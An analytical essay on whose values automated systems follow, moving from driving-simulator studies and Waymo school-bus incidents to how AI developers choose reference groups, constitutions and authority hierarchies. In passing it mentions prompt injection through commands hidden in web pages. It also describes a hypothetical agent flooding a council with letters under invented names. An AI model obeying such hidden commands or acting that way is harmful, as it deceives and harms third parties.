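In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) observed people as they drove, rather than relying on their memories of driving. They recruited 24 students and researchers aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology. Each participant wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along a two-way rural road. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h, and the participant had to overtake traffic moving at 40 km/h while other vehicles approached in the opposite lane.

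The researchers compared two arrangements:

- **Haptic shared control.** The driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver can feel which way the automation is steering.
- **Traded control.** The automation steers alone until the driver pushes hard enough, and then it lets go. It takes over again after the driver has relaxed for more than a second.

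Each participant drove once manually and four times with each arrangement. On every automated run, the automation steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it hadn't detected the rider, and the driver had to prevent the crash. After each run, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they felt in control, responsible and understood by the car, among other things.

With shared control, drivers reacted faster, intervened more often, used less force and kept a longer time margin before a collision. The researchers had to define a reaction and an intervention differently for each arrangement, which may explain part of the difference. Participants also rated shared control higher for control, cooperation, safety and trust, although the researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. They felt about equally responsible in both arrangements.

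The researchers had also predicted 15 links between the driving data and the ratings, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt understood by the car. Contrary to another prediction, people who reacted later felt more in control. A manufacturer that asks only how drivers feel could therefore mistake slow reactions for good control.

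### What driving data reveals

Suryana's dissertation, which includes versions of both studies, concludes that driving data can reveal aspects of tracking, but that behaviour alone cannot reveal tracing. Signs of tracking appear in particular moments, such as a struggle over the steering wheel, and averaging over the whole trip can hide them.

Tracing depends partly on what a person understands and accepts. One Tesla driver kept their hands on the wheel "mostly so I don't get dinged". Another might do so because she feels responsible for the people around her. A steering sensor would record the same thing for both drivers. Some drivers put weight on the wheel to imitate a hand.

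The conclusion about tracing seems right, except that behaviour can show that tracing has failed. A driver who is asleep can't control the car, however sincerely she accepts responsibility for it. The conclusion about tracking is less secure because it rests heavily on the only link that the simulator study confirmed, and that link concerns what drivers feel. The automation in the study followed a recorded path and couldn't adapt to anyone's intentions. As George and colleagues point out, drivers can feel understood just because the steering gives way easily. A manufacturer could therefore raise its score by softening the steering, without making the car track anything new.

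Both studies also collect views only from people in the car. Every automated run in the simulator put a motorcyclist in danger. The time left before a collision is some evidence about that risk, but nobody asked what a motorcyclist would want. A car could satisfy all 99 Tesla drivers and still frighten cyclists, so neither study shows whether real cars track the reasons of cyclists or pedestrians.

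Suryana suggests looking beyond the driver by examining public driving data, such as Waymo's, for gaps between what companies say they value and what their cars do. Researchers could use this data to measure how much room cars leave cyclists on different kinds of street, but they would still have to ask cyclists how much is enough. The Belgian tests in which Tesla's system tried to pass cyclists illegally are a small start.

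### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. The rule mainly protects people who can't vote and aren't paying for the ride, so it is a good test of whether a robotaxi follows the values of anyone besides its customers.

WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that in September 2025 an Atlanta television station aired video of a Waymo robotaxi driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. According to the agency, the car passed close to students getting off the bus. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

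Officials in Texas then reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, whose software it had already finished updating by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Texas authorities had asked Waymo to suspend its service around schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company declined because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

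More incidents followed, and the NTSB began investigating several in Austin, including one on 14 January 2026 that involved a bus on a route for children with special needs. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The inquiry isn't a finding against Waymo. The company says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

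The incidents don't establish that Waymo's software puts riders' time ahead of children's safety. Before the update, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would drive on while its lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software was responding to the bus, but not for long enough. The report's description of the defect also mentions features that keep Waymo's cars from impeding priority vehicles, a term that usually covers ambulances and fire engines. If those features contributed, the conflict was between children's safety and emergency crews' need to get through, and riders' convenience may have had little to do with it.

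Waymo's refusal to suspend service is better evidence of its priorities, because people at the company made that decision knowingly. Riders kept their service and Waymo kept its fares, while children bore whatever risk remained. The company cited a record of "twelve times fewer injury crashes", according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. That record is relevant because suspending the robotaxis could put more human drivers near schools. But even a low rate of crashes with pedestrians doesn't show that children getting off buses are safe, and the Austin school district had asked for a pause only around pick-up and drop-off times.

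### Emergency vehicles

Robotaxis have also got in the way of emergency crews. *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that NHTSA identified a pattern of such interference in July 2026 and demanded a solution. The agency wanted changes by the end of that month, according to KFBK News Radio's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026).

After robotaxis blocked first responders, the state of Texas also introduced rules that require licences, emergency response plans and closer oversight of fleets (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). A new California rule will penalise companies whose vehicles block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, 2026).

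A robotaxi that stops when its software can't interpret a scene may protect its passengers and the people immediately around it. But it may also delay an ambulance for someone several streets away, whom the car's sensors will never detect. A 30-minute threshold does little for that person if their heart has stopped, since they could die within minutes.

Cars can also keep driving when they should stop. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Waymo in San Francisco tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. If companies make their cars less likely to stop, the cars may block fewer ambulances but drive through more police operations, so regulators should count both kinds of incident.

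Passengers sometimes suffer as well. In *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Hively (2026) mentions riders who have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes. A car that stopped suddenly may have protected a pedestrian, even though this was worse for the rider, or it may have braked unnecessarily for a plastic bag.

### What incidents leave open

Incidents can reveal groups that earlier checks missed. A television station helped bring the school bus problem to NHTSA's attention, and a school district kept counting incidents after Waymo said it had fixed the software. But incidents rarely show why a car behaved as it did, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many school buses Waymo's cars stopped for correctly.

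Even a collision can be hard to interpret. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. According to NHTSA, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. To tell whether the car disregarded children, an investigator would need to know whether it had slowed down because of the school, and whether a careful human driver would have hit the child at all.

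### Signs of a wrong reference group

Some patterns should make a company or regulator suspect that a car is following the wrong people's values. Each could also have an innocent explanation:

| Sign | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Users are satisfied while outcomes for others get worse | The car shifts costs onto people outside it | Whether traffic or reporting changed at the same time |
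| Drivers often override the car | The car ignores something they care about | What they do when they take over |
| Complaints come mainly from one neighbourhood | Residents there bear more of the risk | The number of trips there, and how easy it is to complain |
| The average improves while one group does worse | Benefits to a large group hide harm to a small one | Whether the change is larger than chance would produce |

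Overrides are easy to misread. If drivers keep steering further away from cyclists, the car is probably leaving too little room, but it may be protecting cyclists if drivers keep pressing the accelerator to get past. A high count isn't always a bad sign, since people in the simulator study intervened more often with shared control, which they also rated more highly.

Complaint counts need a similar correction for the number of trips. Suppose one district produces 30 complaints from 60,000 trips and another produces 10 from 5,000. The second district has four times as many complaints per trip, despite its lower total. A low count may also mean that people don't know whom to contact. Small children won't report a car that passes too close, so somebody has to look for problems on their behalf.

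### How much mismatch to tolerate

One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control". If no car will pass every check, somebody has to decide which failures are tolerable.

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, address this problem for robots that keep learning after they leave the factory. They argue that perfect alignment is impossible, and that even a closely aligned robot might do something unacceptable. Developers should therefore ask whether the risk that remains after all their precautions meets three conditions:

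- **It is limited.** This depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone could repair the damage.
- **It is justified.** This depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it and who can get protection or compensation. Acceptance by a company, or even by a majority, isn't enough.
- **People can revise the judgement.** Playground equipment that was safe when a town installed it may burn children in hotter summers, so the town has to be able to reconsider.

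These conditions fit cars well. A company can tolerate many late arrivals because the harm from each is limited and easy to put right. A child's death is neither limited nor reversible, even if it is very unlikely. Waymo's decision to keep driving around schools looks weakest on the second condition, because the company accepted a risk to other people's children after their school district had objected.

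However, two people could accept all three conditions and still disagree about whether one failure in 10,000 encounters with a school bus is too many. It would help to agree on a maximum failure rate, and on what happens when a car exceeds it, before the car goes on the road. For example, a city and a company could agree that if any car illegally passes a school bus after a software fix, the fleet stays away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until independent tests show that the problem is gone.

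## Making the same choice for general-purpose AI models

A city and a robotaxi company can agree on a failure rate because both know which streets and which children it covers. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a less well-defined public because their models answer questions, write text and carry out tasks for people in many countries.

Suppose the council plans a cycle lane on the commuter's road. The commuter asks a chatbot to help her write a letter against it, and the cyclist asks the same chatbot for a letter in favour. The developer has to decide whether the model should help both, how it should answer if either asks who is right, and how much it should consider people who will be affected by the result but never use the chatbot.

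### A review of 94 papers

Researchers who work on aligning these models seldom name a reference group. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on value alignment. To select them, the researchers gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited four influential papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. They ranked the 576 by citations and discarded those that mentioned value alignment only in passing. At least two of the researchers read each remaining paper and answered a list of questions, including whose values AI was meant to match.

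They found that 91% of the papers named no specific group whose values a model should follow, and 79% didn't explain what they meant by "values". Most (82%) used preferences as a substitute, typically by having someone pick the better of two answers. Only 29 of the 94 reported how many people did the picking, and the number was usually below 100.

The exact percentages are uncertain. The four starting papers are largely about training models on human preferences, so papers that cite them were likely to use preferences too. Pairs of readers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a paper named a group, but readers who answer "no" for almost every paper will often agree by chance. Corrected for this, their agreement was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even if they had misjudged a dozen papers, more than three-quarters of the sample would still name no group.

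A researcher could reasonably defend the omission for a training method, but not for a model trained with it, because particular people supplied the model's feedback. One of the papers that Smart and colleagues quote presents its method as suitable for any user's preferences and any legal framework, given enough feedback. Someone who develops such a method doesn't have to decide whose preferences it will serve. Smart and colleagues also describe a trend towards replacing human raters with AI models, which are cheaper and faster. That makes the reference group harder to identify, because it now includes whoever shaped the judgements of the model doing the rating.

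Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI were unusually frank about this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), one of the four starting papers. The paper describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly. They wrote that this matched InstructGPT to the preferences of "mostly our labelers and researchers" rather than to human values in general.

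The researchers belonged to the reference group because they wrote the contractors' instructions. OpenAI's customers also had some influence, because many of the training prompts came from them. The contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons, so even 40 people with the same instructions had no single view for the model to learn. Neuman (2026) argues more generally in *Justice After Identity* that a system trained to win raters' approval is aligned with that procedure, "not necessarily with justice".

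### Whose opinions a model gives

Researchers soon began to measure whose opinions a model's answers resembled. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), by Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues, introduced OpinionQA, a data set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The researchers put the questions to nine models and compared the answers with those of US adults as a whole and of 60 demographic groups.

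Their score depends on how far answers would have to move to turn one spread of opinion into another. Suppose a question asks whether cars should leave cyclists more room, the same room or less. In some group, 50% answer "more", 30% "the same" and 20% "less", while a model always answers "more". To match the group, 30% of the model's answers would have to move one step, to "the same", and 20% two steps, to "less", an average of 0.7 steps. The largest possible average is 2, so the model scores 1 − 0.7/2 = 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match.

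On this measure, the models differed from the American public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and well-off people than models without such training were. The models matched some groups badly, including people over 65. One feedback-trained model gave answers approving of President Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Americans did. The study couldn't separate the raters' influence from that of their instructions, but it showed that human feedback doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to humans in general.

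Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops Claude, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA (2023), a set of 2,556 questions from two international surveys. By default, their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Telling the model to answer as someone from a particular country moved its answers towards that country's, but the new answers sometimes reflected stereotypes. Translating the questions into another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to those of its speakers. Someone who asked about cycle lanes in Turkish might therefore have received an answer closer to American opinion than to Turkish opinion.

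Developers replaced the models in both studies long ago. Survey answers are also weak evidence of how a model treats people when it writes a letter or carries out a task.

The PRISM data set, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, came closer to ordinary use. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 live conversations with 21 models and rated the replies. Participants could talk about anything they liked, about their values or about a controversial subject. The researchers linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it and included samples meant to resemble the British and American populations. Both the topics people chose and the models they preferred varied with their background. A developer can use records like these to see which groups are missing and to reweight the ratings, though reweighting has the same drawbacks here as in any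 survey.

### Asking the public to write the rules

Anthropic also trains its models on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In the original version of the method, a model uses the principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to judge which of two answers is better. This transfers much of the raters' influence to whoever writes the list. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate than thousands of private choices by paid raters.

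In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write such a list. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. The participants proposed 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and the researchers chose principles that had support in both. About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's.

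The researchers then trained one model on each list and compared them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias. The two models were about equally good at language and mathematics and had similar political leanings on the OpinionQA questions. On contentious subjects, the public's model was more likely to reframe the matter positively than to refuse to answer.

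This is better evidence than a survey alone, because the researchers checked how the public's input changed a model. The effect was modest, and the similar political leanings suggest that the rest of the training still mattered a great deal. Requiring support from both groups also removes the principles that people disagree about. If drivers and cyclists disagree about who should have priority on narrow roads, the list will include no principle on the question, but the model will still have to reply when the commuter asks.

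*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) criticises the process for offering no formal guarantees, and proposes treating it as an election with several winners. Suppose 100 people choose three principles. Sixty of them approve of A, B and C, and the other 40 approve of D, E and F. Simply taking the most popular principles gives the majority all three. One proportional rule counts a voter's first successful principle as 1 point, the second as 1/2 and the third as 1/3:

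| Principles chosen | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the majority | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Two from the majority, one from the minority | 90 | 40 | **130** |
| One from the majority, two from the minority | 60 | 60 | 120 |

The minority now gets one principle out of three. This is fairer in one sense, but principles can't negotiate the way elected representatives can. If A puts drivers' time first and D puts cyclists' safety first, somebody still has to decide which prevails on a narrow road.

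OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public preferences with the company's existing Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Without reading the Spec, each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI also had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec.

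People agreed with the AI model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably affected how the model interpreted the Spec, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Spec.

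OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 version of the Spec included several improvements based on this input. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-ranking rules. It also didn't show participants the final proposals. It reported changes to the Spec's wording but, unlike Anthropic, no before-and-after test of a model. The participants were therefore advisers, without the limited power to set rules that the public had in Anthropic's experiment.

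*Living constitutions* (November 2026) recommends that "sovereign" models, which a country develops to reduce its dependence on foreign companies, have a constitution that the public keeps revising. It also raises the question of who should be invited to contribute. A national model would have a more definite public than ChatGPT, but residents without citizenship and speakers of the language in other countries would use it too, so the boundary problem would remain on a smaller scale.

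### How developers rank the people involved

Both companies' current rules openly state whom a model should obey. OpenAI published the latest version of its Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised the Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority essentially unchanged.

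OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines that order in detail. "Root" rules come first, and only OpenAI can write them. OpenAI's "system" rules come second and can vary between products or with a user's age. Developers, the business customers who build products on the model, come third, and users come fourth. Guidelines, such as not swearing, come last, and a user can override them implicitly, for example by asking the model to talk like a pirate. Web pages, quoted documents and the output of other software have no authority of their own.

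OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict their users too much to lose business. This competition may protect users, who can switch to another product, but it does nothing for people who aren't customers, just as competition between carmakers does little for pedestrians.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products with Claude, and users. Trust usually follows that order, but not strictly. For example, an operator can limit Claude to questions about cooking but can't turn it against its users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere, and shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules with Anthropic's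 emphasis on character and virtue.

The four roles correspond roughly to people on the commuter's road:

| | OpenAI's rules | Anthropic's rules | Nearest equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Sets limits that nobody else can override | Has the most trust, but Claude can refuse seriously unethical requests | Lawmaker and manufacturer combined |
| Business customer | Directs the model within those limits | Has roughly the trust due to an employer | Robotaxi company |
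| User | Directs it within the limits set by both | Has roughly the trust due to an adult member of the public | Passenger |
| Third party | Can't give it instructions, but should receive care | Can't give it instructions, but their interests count | Cyclist |

The first row contains the largest difference from cars. A carmaker's software must follow traffic rules written by a public authority. AI companies must also obey the law, but they write most of the detailed rules for their models themselves. Himmelreich's objection that carmakers lack the authority to impose their answers on a city therefore applies at least as strongly to AI companies. Public consultation helps only a little as long as the company decides which results to accept.

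Both sets of rules entitle third parties to protection but give them no authority to direct the model. A practical reason is that if a model obeyed whatever it read, anyone could take control of it by hiding a command in a web page. Similarly, a self-driving car should respond to a cyclist who waves it back, because the wave is evidence of danger, but it should not let passers-by choose its destination. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care, one of the five values, as including attention to the circumstances of people the model's work affects.

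How well this protects anyone depends on who can override it. In the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. Letting the user decide makes sense when the side effects are limited to her own files, but less sense when they affect a colleague's, because she can't waive the colleague's protection any more than a passenger can waive a cyclist's. Root-level rules, such as those against breaking the law or exposing private information, would still cover some of these cases.

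### Three kinds of pluralism

Ranking people settles whose instructions prevail, but a model also needs a way to respond when the public disagrees about the answer. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues, in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), distinguish three:

- **Overton pluralism** presents the range of reasonable views. Asked about the cycle lane, the model would set out the cases for safety, journey times, local shops and cost. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.
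- **Steerable pluralism** adapts to a chosen perspective. The model would argue as a driver for the commuter and as a cyclist for the cyclist.
- **Distributional pluralism** matches a population's spread of views. If 60% of residents want the lane, the model would favour it in 60% of its answers.

Presenting a range of views helps someone who hasn't made up her mind, although somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. Neuman warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into separate camps with incompatible values. Steering the model toward a chosen view suits someone who already knows what she wants to argue. Matching the population's spread of views helps a researcher predict a survey, but it's an odd way to advise one person, because her recommendation would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues also found evidence that standard alignment training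 can make models worse at this kind of matching.

None of the three works well alone when a choice falls on other people. Take a town where 80% of residents think cars should leave cyclists five feet and 20% think two feet is enough:

| | What the car would do | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explain the case for each distance | It still has to pass or stay behind |
| Steerable | Use whichever distance its passenger prefers | The passenger decides how much danger the cyclist faces |
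| Distributional | Leave two feet in one pass out of five | It represents the town perfectly and endangers every fifth cyclist |

Steering can work within limits that protect outsiders, such as a minimum passing distance. Choosing by chance can be fair when every option is acceptable, such as when two cars reach a narrow bridge together and either could go first. Presenting a range of views is most useful before residents settle on one rule. For example, a model could show them how a five-foot passing distance would affect journey times and how a two-foot one would feel to a cyclist.

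### Different answers and shared consequences

A chatbot can avoid much of this trouble because it doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. It can write a letter against the cycle lane for the commuter and one in favour for the cyclist. But a car overtaking a cyclist can leave only one gap, even if the passenger and the cyclist would prefer different ones.

But the relevant contrast is between private and shared consequences, and AI models often produce shared ones. The council might ask a model to reduce 400 letters about the lane to one page. The councillors will all read the same summary, so if it gives the cyclists a sentence and the drivers a paragraph, every cyclist in town is affected. The council is the model's user, but the letter writers have the most at stake, and they can't adjust the summary to suit themselves. The Overton approach fits well here, provided the summary also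 includes how many people held each view.

Private answers can also have a collective effect. Suppose 10,000 undecided residents ask a chatbot about the lane before a local vote, and its usual way of describing the subject moves 2% of them from one side to the other. Those 200 people change the gap between the two sides by 400 votes. As with a fleet of cars, a small habit repeated many times has the effect of a policy. No single conversation harmed anyone, and each resident may have been pleased with the answer, so a developer that measures only user satisfaction won't notice the shift.

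Even in a one-on-one conversation, a user can ask a model for help harming someone else. If the commuter asks how to frighten cyclists off her route, the cyclists will bear the consequences of the reply. Both companies therefore limit what their models will help with, however clearly the user asks.

AI agents are the most similar to the car because they take actions instead of only writing replies. OpenAI added two principles for them in September 2025. An agent should act within a scope agreed with its user, like a consultant working for a client, and it should minimise irreversible side effects and disclose them. The agreement covers which actions the agent may take and which side effects are acceptable, but the people who bear those side effects aren't part of it. If the commuter approves a plan to send the council 300 letters under invented names, the agent stays within its agreed scope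 even though it drowns out the real residents.

The test for a car's settings, whether someone outside would have good reason to object, works for these tasks too:

| Task | Who else it affects | What the user can decide alone | What she can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a letter about the lane | Almost nobody until she sends it | Argument and tone | Little |
| Send the letter | The council and other residents | Whether to send it | To sign it with someone else's name |
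| Bargain with a garage over a repair | The mechanic | Her highest price | To have the agent lie about a rival offer |
| Tidy a shared folder | Colleagues who use it | What happens to her own files | To delete theirs |

An agent may sometimes favour its user more openly than a car should, as in the garage example. Anthropic's constitution gives the example of a negotiation, where Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but not represent its interests. That seems right when the other side can refuse a bad offer, as the mechanic can. A cyclist has no such choice about a close pass, and the colleagues with the shared folder are in a similar position, since their files may be gone before they hear about it.

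Most of an agent's tasks can wait, which gives it one advantage over a car. It can ask the colleagues before it deletes anything, whereas a car coming up behind a cyclist at 30 miles an hour has to act on a decision somebody made earlier.
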